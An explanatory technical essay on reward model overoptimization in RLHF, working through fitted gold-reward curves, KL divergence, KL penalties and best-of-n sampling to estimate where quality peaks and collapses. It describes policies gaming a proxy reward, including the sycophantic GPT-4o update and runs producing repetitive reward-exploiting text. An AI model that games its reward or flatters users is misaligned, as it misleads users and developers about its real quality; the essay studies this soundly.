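# Whether Training Runs Reach the KL Divergences Where Fitted Curves Predict Gold Reward Will Peak and Collapse

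## Gold reward, proxy reward and KL divergence

Reward model overoptimization can occur when developers train a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality. The model improves at first, but with further training its score keeps rising while its actual quality levels off and then drops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted simple curves to this pattern. The curves relate the change in a model's quality to how far training has moved the model from its starting point, measured as KL divergence. Quality peaks at one KL divergence, returns to its starting level at a larger one, and then falls below it. The curves extend indefinitely, but training runs end, so whether a run reaches either point depends on how much KL divergence it builds up.

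The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models that summarize Reddit posts. They showed people pairs of summaries and asked which was better, then trained a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model takes a post and a summary and outputs a score. The difference between two summaries' scores is the predicted log odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. They then trained the summarizer by reinforcement learning. It generates a summary, the reward model scores it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The model being trained is called the "policy", and the model before reinforcement learning is the initial policy. The initial policy is already fairly competent, since both Stiennon and colleagues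 and Gao and colleagues started from models fine-tuned on human-written examples.

### Why the two rewards separate

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The gold reward is the measure that researchers treat as the truth, which the proxy approximates. Ideally it would be human judgment, but fitting a curve takes precise measurements at many points along a run, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained the policy against a proxy only, but scored it with both the proxy and the gold model.

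This makes the gold reward easy to measure, but a curve fitted to a gold model leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, in which case results from the synthetic setup might not carry over.

Noise alone would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with the gold reward and the noise both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects for both high gold reward and high noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a 2-point rise in the proxy brings a 1-point rise in gold reward on average. The gold reward never falls under these assumptions, so they can't fully explain a measured decline.

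Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to responses that drift outside the range the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are longer than is useful. This is their interpretation of the curves; they didn't isolate the mechanism in a separate experiment. It is consistent with Stiennon and colleagues' concern that a reward model with limited capacity, trained on few comparisons from a narrow range of summaries, will at some point start giving useless evaluations.

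Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert points out that an overoptimized model has improved at the proxy, even on held-out data, and that the fault lies in what the proxy measures. His example from a deployed product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which looked good on offline benchmarks but which OpenAI withdrew after three days because the model validated nearly anything users told it. Part of its reward came from a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

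### KL divergence and its square root

The KL divergence of the trained policy π from the initial policy π₀ is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y sampled from π. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

Take a model that can only answer yes or no, and initially gives each answer half the time. After training it says yes three times in four. The KL is

0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

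If the model always answered yes, the KL would be log 2, or 0.693 nats, the most that training toward yes can produce in this model. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.144 instead of 0.131. This asymmetry is one reason KL is not a true distance, though people often call it one. The fitted curves use the KL with the trained policy first.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers a way to interpret larger KL values. If the new policy is the old one restricted to a subset of its responses, the KL is the negative log of the probability that a response from the old policy falls in that subset. A KL of 10 nats is like restricting a model to a set of responses it would have produced about once in 22,000 tries, and 50 nats is like restricting it to a set it would have produced about once in 5 × 10²¹.

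The fitted curves use d, the square root of KL, as their horizontal axis. This choice goes back to Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward rose roughly linearly with √KL for much of training. They explain this by expanding both quantities around the initial policy. KL is at its minimum of zero there, so it grows with the square of a small change in policy. The initial policy has not yet been optimized for reward, so reward is not at a minimum or maximum there and grows in proportion to the change, and so to √KL.

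The yes/no model shows the same thing. Let yes earn 1 point and no earn 0.

| Probability of yes | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.071 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0201 | 0.142 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.833 |

Doubling the shift from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the gain and quadruples the KL, which doubles d, so the gain stays proportional to d. In the last row, the gain is 0.60 times d, compared with 0.71 in the earlier rows. The argument for the square root covers only small changes of policy. The expansion no longer supports using d at the large KLs where a curve might turn negative, although d happened to fit the data well.

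### Per response or per token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the KL of a whole response is a sum with one term for each token position. Each term is the KL between the trained policy's and the starting model's next-token distributions, averaged over the text that the trained policy might have written up to that position. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) includes this identity as a lemma. Nobody computes the sum exactly, because there are far too many possible responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that practical algorithms estimate it from samples. The simplest estimator subtracts each generated token's log-probability under the starting model from its log-probability under the trained policy, then adds up the differences. The average over many responses estimates KL per response.

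Dividing by length instead gives KL per token, which can be a much smaller number. A drift of 0.05 nats per token is about 50 nats per response over 1,000 tokens, or d ≈ 7. Over a 48-token summary, the longest that Stiennon and colleagues wanted, it is only 2.4 nats, or d ≈ 1.5. The conversion is rough, since long responses may drift more or less per token than short ones. The fitted curves use KL per response, so someone who reads a per-token figure off their axis will wrongly conclude that a run has barely drifted.

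Papers often don't state whether they report KL per token or per response, and software can also leave this unclear. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation, for a widely used open training library, describes one logged metric as the mean KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy, without mentioning tokens or responses. In the entry for a neighboring metric, per-token KL is summed over the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that some systems normalize KL by length, and that the string "2024" can take one to four tokens depending on the tokenizer. Per-token figures from different model families may therefore not be in quite the same unit.

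### The KL penalty

Many training runs include a brake on KL. Developers subtract a term from the reward,

total reward = proxy reward − λ × KL,

and measure the KL from a fixed reference policy, normally the initial one. (Much of the literature writes β for λ; it has nothing to do with the β of the fitted curves.) Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in its own training.

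The coefficient λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001 and report that KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by at most about 0.1 points. On their scale, a 0.1-point difference between two responses corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. They suspected that the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

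Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient λ and found that gold reward depended only on the KL a run had reached. In their setup the penalty acted like early stopping, changing how far along the curve a run went but not the curve itself. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. If it holds more widely, a weaker penalty lets a run go further toward the predicted peak, and penalties have become weaker. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, recounts that the first work to apply RLHF to language models chose a target KL and adjusted the coefficient to hold the run near it. Current practice is to use a small fixed coefficient or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL term.

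### Best-of-n sampling

There is a way to optimize against a reward model without any further training. In best-of-n sampling, the initial policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The selected responses follow a new distribution, whose KL from the initial policy is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Let u be a response's percentile by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, among all possible responses. Under the initial policy, u is uniform. The highest of n uniform draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n−1)/n.

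The formula gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. Going much further is impractical because each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound. Its derivation assumes that the n responses are all different. In the yes/no model, best-of-2 yields yes three times in four, so the true KL is 0.131 nats, while the formula gives 0.193. As n grows, the true KL approaches 0.693 nats, but the formula's value keeps increasing. The error is negligible for long responses, which a model almost never repeats word for word, but it could matter for one-word answers at n = 60,000.

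Reinforcement learning can reach a much higher KL than best-of-n, but it also needs much more KL for the same improvement. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, it could typically reach around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same KL. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot and add little KL. Gao and colleagues therefore fit a separate curve to each method and advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between them.

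### What a negative gold reward means

Reward model scores have no natural zero, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change how any two responses compare. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averages 0, and they scale the gold scores to unit variance. A gold reward of −0.5 therefore means that the trained policy's responses score, on average, half a standard deviation below the initial policy's, not that they are harmful or unusable. A policy with a gold reward of 0 has the same average gold score as the initial policy, though it may write very differently.

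Other papers put the zero elsewhere. Stiennon and colleagues normalized their reward model so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and they asked labelers to compare the trained policies with those same summaries. A policy that loses most of these comparisons may still be better than the initial policy. Human judgments can therefore show whether a run has crossed the zero of a fitted curve only if the initial policy was also compared with the reference summaries.

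## Where the fitted curves put the peak and the zero

Gao and colleagues fitted a different equation to each method of optimization. For best-of-n sampling it is

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d).

R is the gold reward, d is the square root of KL per response in nats, and the logarithm is natural. Each method has its own α and β. In both equations, the α term adds gold reward in proportion to d and the β term subtracts from it. The β term grows as d², which is the KL, for best-of-n, but as d log d for reinforcement learning. Because d log d grows only slightly faster than the α term, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a much larger d for the same coefficients.

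Sources sometimes use the first equation for both methods. The AI Agent Knowledge Base, an online reference, gives α√KL − βKL for reinforcement learning, which is d(α − βd) multiplied out. Using the wrong equation greatly changes the predicted collapse region. If α/β is 3, the best-of-n equation peaks at 2.25 nats and crosses zero at 9 nats, while the reinforcement learning equation peaks at about 55 nats and crosses zero at about 403.

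### Best-of-n

The slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β. Putting that value back into the equation gives the height of the peak:

(α/2β) × (α − α/2) = α²/4β.

Gold reward returns to zero when the bracket α − βd is zero, at d = α/β. This is twice the d of the peak, so in KL terms

peak KL = (α/2β)² and zero-crossing KL = (α/β)²,

and the second is always 4 times the first. If gold reward peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, it returns to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million.

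The paper's caption to a plot of maximum best-of-n gold scores wrongly gives the maximum as α/2β, which could mislead someone using the formulas. The peak occurs at d = α/2β, but its height is α²/4β, and the two values are equal only if α is 2. Gao and colleagues left the error in the version they published at the ICML conference in 2023. The error doesn't affect the locations of the peak and the zero.

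### Reinforcement learning

The slope of αd − βd log d is α − β − β log d. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

At that point the bracket α − β log d equals β, and the height of the peak is β times d. Gold reward returns to zero when log d = α/β, at

d = exp(α/β).

The zero is at e times the d of the peak, so

peak KL = exp(2α/β − 2) and zero-crossing KL = exp(2α/β),

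and the second is e², or about 7.4, times the first. This factor doesn't depend on α or β. If a run's gold reward peaks at 20 nats and the equation holds, the zero is at about 148 nats.

The equation can't be right very near the start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues note this, but they kept the equation because the finite-slope alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed a third coefficient. The logarithm also changes what α means. It is the initial slope of the curve for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning it is the gold reward at a KL of 1 nat, where d = 1 and log d is zero.

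The table gives the peak and the zero for three ratios of α to β.

| α/β | Peak KL (nats) | Zero-crossing KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 20 | 148 |
| 3.0 | 55 | 403 |
| 3.5 | 148 | 1,097 |

These ratios are illustrative because Gao and colleagues print no values for the coefficients. They plot three of the four against reward model size, but not α for reinforcement learning, so the plots aren't enough to work out α/β for that method.

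Two reported results give rough estimates of α/β. OpenAI's reinforcement learning peak of around 10 nats corresponds to a ratio of 2.15 and a zero near 74 nats. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy against much smaller reward models, and its gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. If zero on their scale is the initial policy's score, that corresponds to a ratio of 2.65 and a peak near 27 nats. Each ratio is calculated from a single point and assumes that the equation holds.

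### Sensitivity to the fit

The peak KL and the zero-crossing KL both grow exponentially with α/β, so raising the ratio by 1 multiplies each by 7.4. In the table, a run that ends at 148 nats has lost everything it gained if the ratio is 2.5, but is at its peak if the ratio is 3.5. At a ratio of 3, a 10% error in α/β moves both points by a factor of about 1.8. For best-of-n, the same percentage error in the ratio moves the peak and the zero by only about 20%.

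To see how errors of this size might arise, divide the equation by d:

R/d = α − β log d.

R/d plotted against log d is a straight line that equals α at d = 1 and has slope −β. The fitted curve reaches zero where this line crosses the horizontal axis. If a run stops before that point, the zero crossing is an extrapolation.

Suppose that the true values are α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, so the peak is at 55 nats and the zero at 403. A researcher knows that R/d is exactly 0.3 at 1 nat and takes one more measurement at the peak, where the true value is 0.1. The fitted line then puts the zero at 303 nats if that measurement is 10% too low, and at 553 nats if it is 10% too high.

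Now suppose the run stops at 7.4 nats, where R/d is 0.2. The same 10% errors put the zero at 148 or 1,808 nats and the peak at 20 or 245 nats. A real fit uses many points and averages out some of the noise, but a run that ends well before its peak still gives little information about where the zero is.

Rescaling the gold reward doesn't move the peak or the zero crossing, because it multiplies α and β by the same factor. Measuring the reward from a baseline other than the initial policy moves the zero crossing but not the peak.

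### How fast gold reward falls after the peak

If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the reinforcement learning equation becomes

R / R at the peak = x(1 − log x),

and the best-of-n equation becomes x(2 − x). All curves of one type therefore have the same shape once KL is expressed as a multiple of the peak KL.

| KL as a multiple of peak KL | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gold reward | Best-of-n: share of peak gold reward |
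|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 | 0% | −195% |
| 12.9 | −100% | −571% |

The reinforcement learning curve is flat around its peak. A run that stops anywhere between half and twice the peak KL keeps more than 90% of the maximum gain. At 4 times the peak KL it still keeps 61%, while best-of-n has lost all of its gain. A developer who badly overshoots the peak will therefore usually still end up with a better model than the initial policy. The model falls as far below the initial policy as it was above it at the peak only when it reaches nearly 13 times the peak KL.

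It also makes the start of the decline hard to see. Suppose people prefer the best checkpoint to the initial policy 70% of the time, which is 20 points above an even split. At twice the peak KL, the curve implies a loss of 8% of that advantage, which would lower the win rate by roughly 1.6 points. That is less than the standard error with 400 comparisons, which is about 2.3 points.

Data from around the peak may not show which equation applies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning equation to models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The equation had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but the best-of-n equation, a quadratic in d, did about as well. The reinforcement learning equation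 puts the zero at 7.4 times the peak KL and the best-of-n equation puts it at 4 times, so two fits of similar quality can disagree considerably about where collapse begins.

### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the size of the proxy reward model. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all sizes, and only β changed, falling as the reward model grew.

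"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the gap between the proxy reward's slope and α to selection for noise, and β mostly to responses outside the reward model's training range. On this interpretation, a larger reward model is more robust on unfamiliar responses, but in reinforcement learning it doesn't improve the early gain in gold reward.

With α fixed, even modest reductions in β move the peak a long way. In this example, α stays at 0.3 and β falls in equal steps, as it would under a logarithmic trend if reward model size were multiplied by the same factor each time. The values are again illustrative.

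| β | α/β | Peak KL (nats) | Zero-crossing KL (nats) | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.50 | 20 | 148 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 3.00 | 55 | 403 | 0.74 |
| 0.08 | 3.75 | 245 | 1,808 | 1.25 |

The first step multiplies the peak KL by 2.7 and the second by 4.5. This fits Lambert's description of the plotted curves, which peak later and decline more gently for larger proxy reward models.

The trend in β can't continue indefinitely, since β would reach zero at some finite reward model size and the curve would never peak. The measured β may also be too low for the largest reward models. In the conference version, Gao and colleagues say that their synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Their largest proxy was half the gold model's size. Peaks for large reward models might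 come earlier than the trend in β suggests when human preferences are the gold reward.

A larger policy doesn't seem to move the peak. In the same experiments, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but that α and β didn't follow a clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

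Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive such a pattern from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer sees M pairwise comparisons. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

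σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit, the familiar square root, depends on KL alone, while the second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so once KL passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons can't support any further gain. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing KL in proportion to log(pM). If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data only about doubles the KL worth using.

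Their experiments covered that same range of M, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. For the two larger proxies, √log M also fit better than log M by a statistically significant margin.

If peak gold reward grows as √log M and peak KL grows as log M, then the best-of-n coefficient α must stay constant and β must fall as 1/√log M. This is an inference, because Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak, not α and β. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and left policy training to future work. If β fell in the same way for reinforcement learning, the exponential would make the peak KL grow much faster than log M.

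### Refreshing the reward model

Partway through training, developers can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues work out what their equation implies for k such rounds, assuming that α and β are the same in every round and that the total d is the sum of the values from each round.

If the rounds cover a total distance d in equal parts, each covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Since log(d/k) is log d − log k, all k rounds together give

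R = d(α + β log k − β log d).

This is the original equation with α replaced by α + β log k, so α/β rises by log k. The d and gold reward at the peak are therefore multiplied by k, and the KL at both the peak and the zero is multiplied by k². With an α/β of 3, four rounds would move the peak from 55 to 874 nats and the zero from 403 to about 6,455. Each round goes as far as its own peak, and then a new reward model allows the next round to go equally far in d.

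Gao and colleagues warn that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, because the equation breaks down at small distances. The equation implies that dividing a fixed distance into ever more rounds would raise gold reward without limit, which is clearly wrong.

The predicted peak KL also depends heavily on the assumption that d adds up across rounds. They base this on single runs without a KL penalty, where KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. This would happen if training kept pushing the policy in one direction. If each new reward model pushed it in an unrelated direction, the KLs would add instead, as squared lengths do in Pythagoras's theorem. The peak KL would then grow by a factor of k, and four rounds would move it from 55 to only 218 nats.

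Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of reward model training and reinforcement learning against a fixed gold model. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The most reliable procedure pooled the preference data from all rounds and restarted from the initial policy each time. Gold scores improved from round to round and stayed positive at KLs where the first round's scores had turned negative, but the improvements shrank after about three rounds. Because the policy restarted, its KL from the initial policy didn't accumulate across rounds. The improvement came from better reward models, so the coefficients can't have stayed constant, as the formula assumes they do.

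Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to what the formula describes, and it did worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its outputs after prolonged training. The experiment isn't a fair test of the k² result, because the formula's best case has each round stop at its own peak. They trained for a fixed number of steps, and the first round had gone far past its peak when the second began. They conclude that stopping early matters more when the policy carries over between rounds.

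## How far KL can grow in principle

The fitted curves extend to any KL, but a policy can reach only some of those values. The main limit is the number of samples for best-of-n, and the KL penalty or the number of training steps for reinforcement learning. Response length also sets a maximum for both methods.

### Samples needed for best-of-n

For large n, the best-of-n formula log n − (n−1)/n is close to log n − 1. Reaching K nats therefore takes about

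n = exp(K + 1)

samples for each prompt. Since the zero-crossing KL is 4 times the peak KL, the zero takes vastly more samples than the peak.

| Peak KL (nats) | Samples at the peak | Zero-crossing KL (nats) | Samples at the zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 12 | 440,000 |
| 5 | 400 | 20 | 1.3 billion |
| 7 | 3,000 | 28 | 4 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 60,000 | 40 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

If reaching the peak takes N samples, reaching the point where predicted gold reward falls back to zero takes about N⁴/20. At a million samples per second, drawing the samples for the last entry in the table would take about 20,000 years for a single prompt.

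Passing the peak is easy by comparison. If gold reward peaks at 5 nats, drawing 1,000 samples already goes slightly too far. Drawing 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues used, only reaches 10 nats, twice the peak KL, where the curve still predicts 83% of the peak gain. The predicted gain would fall to zero at 60,000 samples only if the reward model were so poor that gold reward peaked at 2.5 nats, or about 32 samples.

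These numbers apply to choosing among whole responses. In blockwise best-of-n, the model writes several versions of the next stretch of text, a scorer picks one, and the model continues from there. The KLs of the separate choices add up. Ten blocks with ten candidates each can give up to 14 nats while generating about as much text as ten full responses. Reaching 14 nats by choosing among whole responses would take over 3 million samples. Beirami and colleagues extend their upper bound on KL to the blockwise method and say that it generally achieves a similar tradeoff between reward and KL with a tenth of the samples. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to whole responses, so it may not predict where gold reward peaks under blockwise selection.

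Reinforcement learning similarly avoids needing exponentially more samples as KL grows. Each step samples from the current policy rather than the initial one, so responses that were extremely rare at first can become common enough to reinforce.

### Response length

The KL is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over responses y from the trained policy π. A probability is at most 1, so log π(y) is never positive, and dropping it gives

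KL ≤ average of −log π₀(y).

The surprisal of a response y under the initial policy is −log π₀(y), which is large when the initial policy would rarely have written y. The KL equals the expected surprisal only if the trained policy always gives the same response to a given prompt.

A language model normally gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so the surprisal of a finite response, which is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, is finite. If no token has a probability below p, a response of L tokens has a surprisal of at most L × log(1/p). The maximum KL is therefore finite but grows in proportion to length.

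KL can be very large even for short text. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that a reward model scores highly. The best one they report is 133 tokens long and has a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2 chat, their initial policy. A policy that always produced this sequence would have a KL of about 1,340 nats. That is beyond the zero crossing for all three α/β ratios considered earlier, the largest of which puts it at 1,097 nats.

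A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like the initial policy, would have a KL of about

0.01 × (1,340 + log 0.01) = 13.4 nats.

It would gain only about 0.02 points of reward. A KL of 13 nats can therefore mean a moderate change to every response or an extreme change to one in a hundred.

Length matters more when responses have to stay readable. With an α/β of 3, predicted gold reward falls back to zero at 403 nats. For a 48-token summary, this is 8.4 nats per token, so the trained policy would have to choose tokens that the initial policy typically gave a probability of about 1 in 4,400. For a 1,000-token response, it is 0.4 nats per token, or a typical probability of about two in three. The need to stay readable can therefore keep short responses out of the collapse region, but it restricts long ones very little. This comparison assumes that α and β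 are the same for both lengths, which may not be true.

The limit is tighter for any particular reward model. With no penalty and unlimited optimization, a policy would always give the response with the highest proxy reward, and its KL would be the negative log of that response's probability under the initial policy. Best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows. If the highest-scoring answer to a question is a single word with an initial probability of 1%, neither method can raise the KL on that question above 4.6 nats by improving the proxy reward.

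KL has a finite maximum once the initial policy and the maximum length are fixed, although no single number limits it for every pair of models and every length. Some papers nonetheless describe KL as unbounded. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) does so because a policy can concentrate on responses to which the other policy gives a probability near zero. But even a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ has a surprisal of only 230 nats. Lin and colleagues considered maximizing KL from a hypothetical policy that relies on memorized answers, and a maximum of thousands of nats would make little practical difference for that purpose.

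KL is infinite only if the trained policy can produce a response to which the initial policy gives exactly zero probability. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a case with three possible responses, of which the initial policy can produce only two. Training on preference pairs without a separate reward model can then give the third response some probability, because the data never include it. In a real language model, a probability of exactly zero would require a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens, or a value so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

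### What a KL penalty allows

The initial policy has a KL of zero, so it pays no penalty. A trained policy that does at least as well on the penalized reward must have gained enough proxy reward to cover its own penalty:

gain in proxy reward − λ × KL ≥ 0, so KL ≤ (gain in proxy reward)/λ.

Song and colleagues prove a version of this for reward models whose scores all lie between −R and R. The gain is then at most 2R, and the KL is at most 2R/λ.

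With the λ of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, each point of proxy reward permits 1,000 nats, so a run that gained 2 points could in principle reach 2,000 nats. Larger coefficients permit less. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports the best human ratings at a λ of around 0.01 to 0.02, or 50 to 100 nats per point, and poor ratings at both 0 and 2. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used coefficients of 0.03 and 0.1 for two summarization tasks. These coefficients permit about 33 and 10 nats per point.

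These figures are comparable only if the reward models use the same scale. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing λ by 10. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to a variance of 1 on the initial policy's responses, while Bai and colleagues used raw preference scores.

The inequality gives the largest KL that could pay for itself, but a well-optimized run should stop earlier. Suppose proxy reward rises in proportion to d, as it roughly does for much of training, with slope c. The penalized reward is then cd − λd², which is highest at

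d = c/2λ, or KL = (c/2λ)².

The inequality allows d to be at most c/λ, which is twice the best d. Because KL scales with the square of d, the best KL is a quarter of the largest KL allowed. Halving λ quadruples both KL values.

If proxy reward rises by an illustrative 0.5 points per unit of d, and the gold reward curve has an α/β of 3, the penalized reward is highest at the gold peak of 55 nats when λ is 0.034, and at the zero of 403 nats when λ is 0.012. With any λ below 0.012, a fully optimized policy would end up in the collapse region. At 0.001 the best KL would be 62,500 nats, more than a response of ordinary length could reach without becoming gibberish. A penalty that weak does almost nothing to keep a run out of the collapse region, so something else has to. Proxy reward may not stay proportional to d at such distances.

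The penalty also limits only the distance from the current reference policy. It puts no fixed limit on KL from the initial policy if developers reset the reference partway through, as *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends for long runs.

### Holding KL near a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted λ during training:

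error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new λ = λ × (1 + 0.1 × error).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so λ rises by 2%. Doubling λ would take 35 such updates. If the policy is at 10.5 nats, λ rises by only 0.5%. The controller has no maximum λ, so it can keep strengthening the penalty for as long as KL stays above the target. The controller also makes the scale of the reward model less important, because λ adjusts to it.

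Their targets were 6 nats for vivid descriptions, 10 for positive sentiment and 8 for an experiment with simulated labels, all with 24-token continuations. When such a controller works, the developer chooses where on the gold reward curve the run ends. A target of 10 nats is before the peak if α/β is above about 2.15.

However, runs can exceed the KL target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes runs with adaptive control and an initial λ of 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers discarded any run that ended with a KL above 20 because, in their experience, larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. Because of such filtering, published KLs can understate how far training runs sometimes go.

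An adaptive penalty can also cause a decline that looks like overoptimization. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO without a penalty reached a high reward at a much higher KL. With an adaptive controller that started at 0.05, reward began to drop midway through training. The researchers attribute the drop to the penalty, which came to dominate the reward because the policy had moved so far. A falling reward in such a run therefore doesn't show by itself that the run has passed the peak of a gold reward curve.

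A model can also keep changing while its KL stays steady. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) reports runs with a fixed KL budget in which the KL of responses stayed nearly flat while the probabilities the model assigned to the prompts kept drifting from their initial values. The fitted curves use only the KL of responses, so they don't account for this drift.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts its KL coefficient according to the sign of the training reward, rather than to reach a particular KL. A run described as having "adaptive KL control" may therefore not have had a KL target.

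### Training steps

When Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The reinforcement learning curve falls to zero at e times the value of d where it peaks, so it should reach zero after about 2.7 times as many steps as it takes to peak.

For example, if gold reward peaks at step 1,000, the curve predicts that the policy will have lost 39% of its gain by step 2,000 and all of it by about step 2,700. By step 3,600, gold reward would be as far below the initial policy's as it was above it at the peak. A training run that peaks at step 400 would lose its whole gain by about step 1,100, whereas best-of-n with a peak at 400 samples would need over a billion samples to do so.

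The factor of 2.7 depends on KL growing quadratically with the number of steps, which requires training to keep moving in the same direction. If the steps went in unrelated directions, reaching the KL where predicted gold reward falls back to zero would take 7.4 times as many steps as reaching the peak.

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for a steady direction. They studied 13 setups with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as whether the final answer is correct. They tracked the models' weights and the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of texts. For both, straight lines typically explained more than 70% of the variation over training. They attribute this to the noise in individual updates canceling out over many steps, which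 leaves a consistent push toward the most common successful patterns.

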